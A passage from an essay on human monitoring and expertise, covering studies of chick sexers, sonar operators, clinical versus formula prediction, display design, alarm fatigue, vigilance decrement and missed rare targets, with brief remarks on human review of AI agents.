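Expert perception can also be narrow. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was about the size of a matchbook, 48 times larger than the average nodule, but 83 per cent of the radiologists did not notice it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

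A program trained only to find nodules would probably have ignored the gorilla too, so the result is not a reason to replace the radiologists. But it suggests that experts who are looking for one thing can't be relied on to notice anything else unusual.

### Chick sexing and a page of instructions

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, because the males eat feed and lay no eggs. Professional sexers do this by looking at a tiny bump, the "bead", inside the chick's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide, which has made them a favourite example of skill that nobody can put into words.

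Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put an expert chick sexer's skill into words. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important area in 18 pictures. They compared the circled areas and saw that the genital bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

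Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of the task then sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males, and later sorted them again in a different order. Between the two attempts, half of the participants spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and which shapes to look for. Five professional sexers, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, sorted the same pictures.

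| | Pictures sorted correctly | Expected accuracy if each type were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who received no instructions got slightly worse on their second attempt, falling from 59 to 54 per cent, so practice alone does not explain the improvement.

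The results do not show that a minute's reading made the novices better than the professionals. The pictures came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and some were misleading. All five professionals misjudged one in which the camera angle made a concave bead look convex. With a live chick, they can squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. The job also takes manual skill, which the instructions did not teach.

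The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the novices had learned part of the professionals' skill. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, so the novices now tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals.

None of the sexers remembered seeing a diagram like the one in the instructions. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work. They estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and then years to master the rare types. A simple rule probably accounts for much of the early learning, while the rest depends on remembering unusual cases. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed up this later learning too.

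Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein recount that researchers questioned the nurses in detail about particular babies and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses.

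An expert who says "I just see it" may therefore be using a cue that a good interviewer could uncover. The hunch that the radiologists formed after seeing a mammogram for half a second is harder to put into words, because they do not know which part of the image to describe.

### Learning what nobody can state

To build the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. A cue that a specialist could not describe never became a rule, so tacit expertise limited what these systems could do.

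Developers can train a system on examples without interviewing experts about how they decide. To train one to sex chicks, they give it pictures labelled "male" or "female", and it adjusts its calculations until its answers match the labels. The expert has to label each picture but doesn't have to explain the label. Similarly, NET-VISA learned from the events that seismic analysts had accepted, without a description of how the analysts recognised them.

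*Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics*, the 1993 report of a project for the US Office of Naval Research, compares 10 Navy sonar technicians and 12 students with several neural networks. The researchers bounced sonar pulses off small hollow cylinders, some hanging in water and some lying on sand. Listeners had to judge whether each cylinder was brass or steel, whether its shell was thick or thin, and which of three angles it was at.

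Most people found the echoes too hard. On average, both groups were close to chance at judging material and thickness, although two technicians named the angle of cylinders on the sand correctly 94 and 96 per cent of the time. The best student managed 77 per cent. The researchers therefore added an easier task, in which listeners heard someone strike the cylinders in air and had to say whether the striker was metal, plastic or wood. Everyone had seven training sessions in which they learned the right answers, followed by a test without feedback. These are the test results for the struck cylinders:

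| Judgement | Chance | Students | Sonar technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 50% | 71% | 68% |
| Thickness | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| Striker | 33% | 41% | 49% |
| All three correct | 8% | 22% | 27% |

None of the differences between the groups in this test was statistically significant. The technicians did significantly better during the training sessions, mainly because they were better at identifying the striker. This is modest evidence that sonar experience helped, because only four students did each task and the sounds were unlike those the technicians dealt with at work.

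Most of the networks scored between 95 and 100 per cent. These scores overstate how well the networks perform, because the researchers tested each one on the same signals they had used to choose its best version. A fair test would have used signals that played no part in that choice.

Some units inside the networks responded to the same properties of the sounds that the best technicians seemed to use. To find those properties, the researchers recorded which sounds the technicians confused with one another and drew a map that placed similar-sounding items close together. They then looked for properties that matched the map's axes. The technicians seemed to recognise broadside cylinders by a sharp burst in the echo, and to sort struck cylinders partly by how quickly the ringing faded.

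A few of these matches could be coincidences, since the researchers compared many network units across only 12 classes of sound. But the networks learned cues like those the technicians used, such as the burst and the fading, from only the recordings and the correct answers.

### A model of the judge that beats the judge

Learning from experts does not even require a neural network. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took the personality-test profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses were already on record. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from the profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores. For every clinician, Goldberg worked out the set of weights that best reproduced that person's own judgements:

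judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

The x's are the patient's scores, the w's are the weights, and e is whatever the weighted sum does not explain. Goldberg then dropped e and used the weighted sum to judge new cases. According to Kahneman and Klein, these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

The model is derived only from the clinician's judgements, but it can improve on them because it leaves out e. That term contains any subtle insight that the weighted sum misses, but also inconsistency, such as giving different answers about the same profile on different days. If removing e improves the judgements, the inconsistency must have harmed them more than the insight helped. A later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found the same effect in many other studies.

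The model reproduces the clinician's consistent mistakes. If the clinician always gives too much weight to one score, the model will too. Developers can correct such errors by training on outcomes instead of opinions, for example on biopsy results rather than radiologists' verdicts, if they have enough confirmed cases.

### Formulas against clinicians

Goldberg's work was part of a longer dispute about whether professionals or formulas make better predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two, mostly with clinical psychologists as the professionals. The predicted outcomes included academic success, violence and patient relapse. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

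Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of combining data. In the clinical method, a person thinks about the case and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure turns the data into an answer. Someone still has to collect the data, which may take considerable skill.

The largest comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis of 136 studies. The mechanical method was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, it did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65.

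These results matter to anyone who relies on an expert's feel for a case, but they do not apply directly to monitoring. Most of the studies concerned predictions about people's health or behaviour, where even the best cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas do well there because they detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. The two knew of no study of this kind in which clinicians overlooked a strong, reliable cue that the formula used.

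Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, identifies three further conditions behind Meehl's result: the task has few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and success means being right on average. Many monitoring tasks meet the first condition, since the answer is either "signal" or "noise". In 1954 an X-ray or a sonar recording did not meet the second, because a person had to turn it into numbers before a formula could use it. Neural networks now work directly from the image or sound, so the formula's advantage can extend to tasks that once depended on a trained eye or ear.

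Average accuracy is a less natural goal for a monitor, because a detector could have the best average and still miss the one event that its owners built it to catch.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

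In the broken-leg example, the person knows an ordinary fact that anyone could state and understands what it implies, which takes no tacit expertise. An analyst who knows that a mining company announced a blast for ten o'clock is in the same position. The example therefore supports keeping people who have access to information from outside the data stream, but not letting them overrule a machine based on a feeling about data it has already used.

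Even good outside information does harm if people see broken legs too often. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions involve a real exception that makes the formula wrong, and that the formula is right 80 per cent of the time on the other 990. A person overrules it in all 10 exceptional cases and in 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, or about 50. The person gains 10 right answers in the exceptional cases. In the ordinary cases they overrule, they correct about 10 wrong answers and spoil about 40 right ones. They end up with about 20 fewer right answers than the formula alone.

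To come out ahead, this person would have to overrule the formula in no more than about 16 of the 990 ordinary cases.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of a career documenting errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein spent one documenting its successes. When they compared their views, they agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind develops only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein name two:

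- **Regular cues.** Something that the expert can observe must have a stable relationship with the outcome. The expert need not be able to say what it is.
- **A chance to learn them.** The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chick sexers meet both conditions. The shape of the bead is a good guide to a chick's sex, and a sexer handles about a million birds a year. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for every correct bird and charged them 35 cents for every mistake.

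Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because events decades away depend on too many accidents for reliable cues to exist. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients when he checked them, feeling each one's tongue without washing his hands in between.

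Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their hunches are sound, because a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that isn't. Experience in the profession is not enough either, because experts may be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In a 1992 review of which occupations develop expertise, the psychologist James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the good performers and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Monitoring often combines both kinds of work, since someone has to recognise a pattern and then decide what it means.

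Nuclear-test monitoring shows how far apart those two skills can be. Seismic waves follow regular physical laws, and analysts review tens of thousands of events a year. They can check their work against their colleagues' and sometimes against a denser regional network. These are good conditions for learning to recognise and locate an event, though the feedback is slower than in a hatchery.

Analysts who monitor for nuclear tests have had almost no chance to learn what a hidden one looks like, because nobody has confirmed one in the monitoring network's recordings. Reliable cues may exist, but an analyst who dismissed a muffled explosion as a mining blast would probably never learn of the mistake. Years without a known miss could make that analyst more confident without making them better at the task.

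This shortage of confirmed signals also makes automated detection harder. Kahneman and Klein note that a useful algorithm needs a reliable record of outcomes, a body of similar cases, and conditions that will not change too much. A developer with no recordings of hidden tests has to train the algorithm on substitutes, such as announced tests or simulated explosions, and hope the results carry over.

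The analysts do know the noise well, and someone who has studied thousands of earthquakes and quarry blasts may notice an event that resembles neither. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and they cite doctors who realise that a patient's symptoms match no illness they know. Analysts need continued practice to keep this ability, and they may lose that practice if software takes over the routine cases. When they do notice a strange event, they still have to judge whether it was a nuclear test, and they have had hardly any feedback on such judgements.

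## How displays change what a watcher detects

Experts can only use cues they can see or hear. The seismic analysts, for example, missed some events that they accepted as real once a program showed them the candidates. A test of people against a machine is therefore partly a test of the screen, loudspeaker or list of alerts the people used. Someone who loses to a program might have beaten it with the same data and training but a better display.

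### Turning a faint tone into a line

A ship's machinery makes steady tones, which may be fainter than the noise of the sea. An operator who listens for them hears only the current sound and has to remember what came before. A waterfall display keeps recent readings on the screen. The War Zone's *Veteran submariner on how sonar crews tirelessly hunt enemies* describes one that shows how much sound arrives from each direction. New readings appear at the top and move down as later ones arrive, so a ship that stays in roughly the same direction leaves a streak.

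Navies use a similar display, called lofar, to look for tones. The equipment splits the sound into narrow frequency bands and draws the strength of each band as a lighter or darker mark. This produces a spectrogram, with frequency along the horizontal axis and time along the vertical. Moll (1976), in *Detection Performance of an Operator Using Lofar*, explains that a steady tone appears on it as a line. In a single row, the tone may be no darker than dozens of random marks, but it keeps darkening the same column while the random marks fall in different places from row to row.

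Suppose that a tone raises the average darkness of its column by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. Someone who sees one row has a d′ of 0.3, which is little better than guessing. Averaging n independent rows leaves the tone's contribution unchanged but divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so

d′ = 0.3 × √n

After averaging over 100 rows, d′ is 3. An operator looking at the whole picture does some of this averaging by eye and can use several minutes of sound at a glance.

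People do not average perfectly. Moll predicted operators' performance from how the visual system was known to respond to long, thin lines, and the predictions agreed well with laboratory measurements. Longer records helped operators detect fainter tones, but each extra minute helped less than the one before. Operators also did better when they looked along the line at a shallow angle, as sonar crews already did. Compressing the time axis by a factor of 2.5 had a much smaller effect, letting operators detect tones about 9 per cent weaker on a ten-minute record.

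A model that assumed perfect averaging overestimated the operators' sensitivity by at least 4 decibels, and the error grew with the length of the record. A perfect detector would therefore have needed less than half the signal power that the operators needed. The waterfall display made faint tones visible, but the operators still didn't use a good deal of the evidence that a machine could have used.

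### What the US Navy learned about sonar displays

Deciding what made a sound, called target classification, is harder than noticing the sound. *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals* (Mackie, 1974) summarises a US Navy research programme on this task. The programme began with a review of displays for active sonar, which sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. Designers had built these displays to help operators detect targets, and they gave few clues to what the targets were. The researchers warned that the resulting false alarms could cancel out the gain in detection, and Mackie reports that this happened with several new systems.

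The team then tested submarine sonar operators, who classified targets better with sound and a picture than with sound alone. Mackie gives no figure for the difference. At the time, crews seldom used the video display for classification, so testing them at their normal work would have underestimated what they could do.

Some changes to the sound helped operators recognise clues without making them significantly better at naming the target. Other Navy researchers had more success with a logic tree, a chart that leads from the clues to a conclusion. Operators apparently needed help using the clues as well as hearing them.

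In a later experiment, experienced operators on a one-day refresher course classified each recording four times, with more information each time. The results give some idea of how useful each kind of help was.

| What the operator had to go on | Correct |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds of sound | 39% |
| Up to 5 minutes of sound | 44% |
| The operator's own judgements on eight standard clues, plus a count of the beats in the sound | 49% |
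| The correct clues and beat count | 57% |

Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points when the screen showed the correct clues, so the operators had been misjudging some of them. Yet 43 per cent of their answers were still wrong. They probably made some of these errors through faulty reasoning and others because, as Mackie notes, threatening and harmless vessels can sound alike. The operators always went through the steps in the same order, so part of the improvement may have come from having another try.

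### Displays that combine readings

Watchers often have to combine several readings, and a display can show some of these combinations directly. If one reading sets the height of a rectangle and another sets its width, the viewer can see their product as the area and their ratio as the shape. Psychologists call such properties emergent features because they appear only when the parts form a whole. A display built around them is called a configural display.

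*The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress* (Wickens, 1990) summarises an experiment by K. Zhang that tested this idea. Participants in a simulated flight judged a possible threat from two readings, sometimes while searching another part of the screen. Zhang presented the readings as the height and width of a rectangle, as two separate bars, or as the height and colour of a single bar.

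When participants had to combine the readings, they were fastest with the rectangle and slowest with the coloured bar (F(2,26) = 8.24, p < 0.01). F, which compares the variation between displays with the variation expected by chance, would be around 1 if the display made no difference. When participants had to read one value on its own, the coloured bar was best and the rectangle worst. Errors did not differ significantly between displays. Wickens does not give the response times, so the size of the rectangle's speed advantage is unclear.

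The reversal fits a broader rule, which Wickens and Carswell set out in *Proximity compatibility principle*. It holds that information for the same task should be close together "in perceptual space". That can mean putting it side by side, giving it the same colour or making it part of the same object. (By this rule, a reviewer might judge an AI agent's whole plan more easily than a series of separate permission prompts.)

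Wickens and Anthony Andre tested the principle with a display that warned pilots of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The risk depended on three readings combined. Giving them the same colour helped people combine them, and giving each its own colour helped people pick one out. Moving the three readings closer together made no difference, but people did worse the closer irrelevant information was to them. A designer who just moves the important gauges together may therefore gain nothing, or make things worse by crowding them.

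Ecological interface design starts from the laws that govern the monitored system. Kim Vicente developed it from the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied how operators deal with faults. Vicente tested it on DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs, in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991). A conventional display showed the state of the equipment, and the ecological one also showed what the equipment was doing as a system. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that Vicente organised this information around the balance of mass and energy.

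A mass balance can reveal a fault that no single reading would. Suppose water enters a tank at 10 litres a minute and leaves at 6. The tank should gain 4 litres a minute, so if it gains only 1, either 3 litres a minute are leaking or a sensor is wrong. Each reading could be within its normal range, and then alarms on the individual readings would not go off.

Vicente asked novices and people with theoretical training to diagnose events in the plant and recall its state. The results suggested that the ecological display gave more support for solving unfamiliar problems. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* tested detection more directly, using a simulation of a 220-node university network. People found faults faster with the ecological display. When faults were frequent, they also found more of them and diagnosed them more accurately. These results are encouraging,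 but the last two benefits may not extend to people watching for rare events.

### When alarms flood the watcher

An alarm is a display that prompts people to look. Lowering its threshold lets the machine detect more signals, but the extra alarms can make people stop responding.

Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, studied oxygen monitors on 49 newborn babies, nearly all premature, in a Kenyan hospital. The monitors produced 565,413 alarms in 16,212 hours, and 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. Half of the oxygen readings were outside the default limits of 85 to 96 per cent, mostly above the upper limit. The study protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do this consistently, so many of the alarms may have been for healthy babies.

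Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, measured how staff responded to alarms in two intensive care units at an Israeli hospital. Trained observers recorded 723 alarms and counted any visible reaction as a response, even a glance at the monitor. The analysis left out alarms the observers judged irrelevant. Staff still responded to only about 65 per cent of monitor alarms in the children's unit and 64 per cent in the adult unit.

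The hospital then let nurses set the alarm limits themselves. The response rate in the children's unit rose to 69 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the adult unit it fell to 45 per cent according to the detailed results, although the study's abstract reports an unchanged 50 per cent. The study had no comparison unit, so it cannot show whether the new policy caused either change.

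If a monitor catches 90 per cent of emergencies and staff respond to a random 65 per cent of its alarms, fewer than 60 per cent of emergencies get a response. Staff choose which alarms to answer, though. In *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, a 2024 observational study, they mostly paused or ignored alarms that weren't red. They also learned how a patient was doing from the pattern of alarms that needed no action.

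Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce the number of alerts. Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, examined a Dutch hospital's programme for 174 patients who measured their blood pressure at home. Nurses dealt with 3,646 alerts in 2,101 batches, and 77 per cent of the batches involved only paperwork. Raising the limits by 10 mmHg for systolic pressure and 5 for diastolic would have cut blood-pressure alerts by about half. But 150 batches led to a change in treatment, and the researchers did not count how many of those changes the higher limits would have prevented.

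A short delay can be a better remedy. Masabo and colleagues cite earlier research in which waiting 15 seconds before sounding an alarm cut alarms by 70 per cent. If harmless dips in oxygen are usually brief and dangerous ones usually last, the delay makes the alarm better at telling them apart because, like the waterfall, it uses information gathered over time.

The numbers are even worse in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre (a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of them, about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. According to *SherAgent* (2026), an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 10 minutes each, 24,000 alerts would keep 500 people busy for an eight-hour day.

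Since analysts cannot read every alert, the order of the list affects what they detect. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, compared ways of ranking alerts in eight datasets. One dataset came from a company where a single detection system produced 15,060 alerts in a week. The simplest method ranked alerts by the severity level each detection rule's author chose. The best method also used whether several alerts, or several kinds of alert, affected the same computer within a short time, and whether the alerts were rare or irregular.

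The average AUC was 0.72 for severity alone and 0.92 for the combined method. Analysts who work down the list until their time runs out should therefore find more attacks with the combined method. Uetz and colleagues calculated these figures from labelled alerts and did not test any analysts. Most of their data came from testbeds, where attacks may stand out more than they do in a real company.

### Marks on the image

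Programs that help people read medical scans usually mark the places that look suspicious. The display can show all these marks from the start, or show each mark only when the reader asks about that place.

Showing a program's marks only on request can help a reader correct a wrong judgement, but not find something they overlooked. Suppose a scan contains two tumours, and the reader overlooks one and dismisses the other as harmless. The program marks both, along with three healthy spots. If all the marks are visible from the start, they draw attention to both tumours, but also to the healthy spots. If the reader has to click on a place to see its mark, they can check the tumour they dismissed and reconsider, but they will still miss the one they overlooked because they won't click there.

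Visible marks might also change what the reader sees. In one of the Navy experiments Mackie describes, experienced sonar operators listened to recordings after hearing a suggestion about what the target was. Half the suggestions were right, and the rest were plausible but wrong. The suggestions influenced which clues the operators reported hearing.

Marks on a scan can influence the reader's judgement, and one way to limit this is to let the reader search the scan before revealing all the marks. In the example above, this gives the reader a second chance to detect both tumours, though it takes longer. The sonar experiment supports this order only indirectly, because it used sounds rather than marks on images.

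### A fifth of a second per image

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, searched for sea mines by showing people small pieces of sonar images for only a fifth of a second each, R&D World reports. Sensors on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and software used it to judge whether the person had noticed something. At that speed, 3,400 pieces take about 11 minutes.

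The images came from test fields in San Diego Bay, where 150 dummy mines were in known positions. A program first removed pieces of the images that were unlikely to contain a mine, using a series of classifiers, each designed to keep 99.5 per cent of the mines and only half of the false alarms. If ten such classifiers worked independently, they would keep about 95 per cent of the mines and 0.1 per cent of the false alarms.

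All six participants did better with the filtered images than with the full set, and some did better than the program alone. A sample of six is weak evidence of how often a person would improve on the program. But the result shows that a first glance can be useful even when the viewer has no time to think, much as radiologists could sense an abnormal mammogram in half a second. A weakness of this arrangement, as with triage generally, is that nobody sees a mine that the program filters out.

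### Whether better displays only postpone automation

A display that makes a signal obvious to a person may also make it easy for a classifier to detect. In that case, designing better displays just prepares the task for automation.

Much of the evidence fits this view. A computer can average the columns of a lofar picture without the 4-decibel loss that Moll found in human operators. The neural network that beat a human analyst at finding blue whale calls worked from spectrograms, the same kind of picture people use. A program could also check the water balance in Vicente's plant every second.

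AI systems can now also do some of the investigating. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates security alerts recognised 97.1 per cent of the true ones and correctly dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false ones. The paper estimates that human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true alerts and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false ones, but those figures come from operational data, not from the same alerts. About 60 per cent of the alerts in the test were true, whereas in a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, almost all of them false, the agent would pass on about 6,400 false alarms a day at the same rate.

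The argument is weaker for events that nobody anticipated. A program can detect that 3 litres of water a minute are missing, but someone may still have to work out whether the cause is a leak, a bad sensor or a valve that a colleague opened. A display that shows how the parts of the plant affect one another helps them find the cause. Similarly, a map of an AI agent's behaviour might help a reviewer notice something no classifier was trained to find.

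Automation can take a long time to arrive. In 1974 Mackie wrote that costly attempts to automate classification in active sonar had been very disappointing. In 2021 small neural networks matched a human expert at classifying underwater targets in sonar images. For much of the time in between, crews depended on what their displays let them see and hear.

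## Rare signals and tired watchers

The second premise of the argument for keeping a person in the loop is that they will be paying attention when a signal comes. If they aren't, even the best display won't help. Psychologists have tested this premise since the 1940s, and it often fails. People miss more signals the longer they watch, and they also miss more when signals are rare, even if they have only just started watching.

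### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar began to miss blips after about half an hour. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007) describes the test he devised. A black pointer moved around a plain white background, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, which the participant had to report. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, at irregular intervals of between 45 seconds and 10 minutes. About one movement in 150, or 0.7 per cent, was a signal.

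Participants missed many more double jumps after the first half-hour, just as the radar operators had missed blips. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and Mackworth found it with sounds too. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect, so a reminder to stay alert is probably a weak safeguard.

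There are two main theories about the cause. According to resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, while according to underload theory, the mind wanders because too little happens. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, judges that resource theory has more support. People rate a watch as more mentally demanding the longer it lasts, which is hard to explain if they are just idle. But resource theory doesn't easily explain the effect of the telephone call, which gave the watcher a change more than a rest.

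Expectation may also play a part. People often start a watch by reporting more signals than there are, then adjust until they report about as many as occur. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this account. Some of what looks like tiredness may therefore be watchers learning how rare the signals are and becoming less willing to report one. Similarly, people who approve an AI coding agent's commands block fewer of them as a session goes on. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every case, and the causes can easily operate together.

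### Less able to tell, or less willing to report

A falling hit rate can mean that watchers have become worse at telling signals from noise, that they have become stricter about what they report as a signal, or that they have stopped looking. Two of the first studies to measure the ability to tell signals from noise (d′) over a watch, both published in 1963, had opposite results on whether it fell.

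In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that discriminability falls only when items come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this by playing sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. In one version, every sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone hidden inside it. In the other, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember the normal loudness. Listeners became stricter about reporting a signal in every condition, but d′ fell only when they listened for louder tones at the fast rate.

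A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies, by See and colleagues, found that the loss of discriminability was much more widespread than Parasuraman's rule predicts. The average effect size was 0.71, where zero would mean no loss. The rule predicts no loss in slow tasks that make no demand on memory, but seven such conditions, with simple sights or sounds as signals, had an average of 0.91. Speed still mattered in some tasks. For example, when watchers had to remember a brightness or loudness, the estimated loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

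Some of this apparent loss may come from the way researchers calculate d′. Suppose a watcher sees 500 noise items in each half of a watch and raises no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the hit rate falls from 80 per cent in the first half to 60 per cent in the second, the calculated d′ falls from 3.93 to 3.34. But the watcher may only have become stricter about what to report. If the true false-alarm rate fell from 0.1 to about 0.01 per cent, d′ did not change, and 500 items are too few to reveal that fall.

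Thomson and colleagues made this objection and tested it by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Discriminability seemed to decline when the researchers counted every word. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the decline disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

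Other researchers dispute how far that result extends, and Klein and Feltmate think the loss of discriminability shouldn't be dismissed entirely. They also describe a newer method that separates out lapses, in which a person fails to respond no matter how strong the signal is. Analysing one large dataset with this method gave evidence of lapses rather than the falling discriminability it had appeared to show. This matters to employers because they may be able to persuade a strict watcher to report more, but persuasion can't help someone report a signal they missed because they weren't looking.

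On balance, watchers usually become stricter, and in some tasks they probably also become worse at telling signals from noise. In Swets's review of studies from the 1970s, the significant declines in d′ were around 20 per cent. After a decline of that size, the detector with a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40 would miss about 14 of 50 signals instead of 10.

### Missing what rarely comes

The double jump in Mackworth's test was brief, so anyone who looked away could miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people who screen medical images or baggage have a picture that stays on the screen until they move on. Yet they also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect does not depend on a long watch.

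Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They set the share of pictures containing a tool at 50, 10 or 1 per cent. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when tools were most common and 30 per cent when they were rarest.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with slightly different prevalences. The table shows the average results for the ten participants who could not change an answer. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from those averages.

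| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The share of tools missed tripled, but d′ stayed the same. The d′ values are rough because a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent is less than one false alarm per person.

Another ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they ended up missing only 4, 10 and 10 per cent of the tools. Many of the original misses were therefore slips, in which people had noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Letting people correct their last answer is a simple safeguard, but it may not be enough for a real checkpoint, since it did not remove the effect in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage.

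A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also found that people set a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2 to 5 per cent of cases contained a target. Few conditions went below 1 per cent, where much real screening takes place.

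Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained screeners miss rare targets too. Buser and colleagues had 71 working screeners search bags, where either half or one in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb. The screeners had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when threats were rarer. Their criterion kept shifting for about the first 20 minutes, although the researchers had told them how common the threats would be, so they seem to have learned the prevalence from the bags.

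(Calculated in the usual way, these screeners' d′ was *higher* when threats were rarer. Buser considers it implausible that rarity made them more skilled. The more likely explanation is that the evidence from bags with threats varies more than the evidence from harmless bags, which violates the equal-spread assumption. Buser therefore relied on a measure that allows for unequal spreads.)

Some kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. Players of the phone game *Airport Scanner* search bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players have much less at stake than airport screeners, but radiologists face a similar spread of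 frequencies. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* notes that architectural distortion, one possible marker of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 1 in 2,000 mammograms.

### Twice the misses with the same skill

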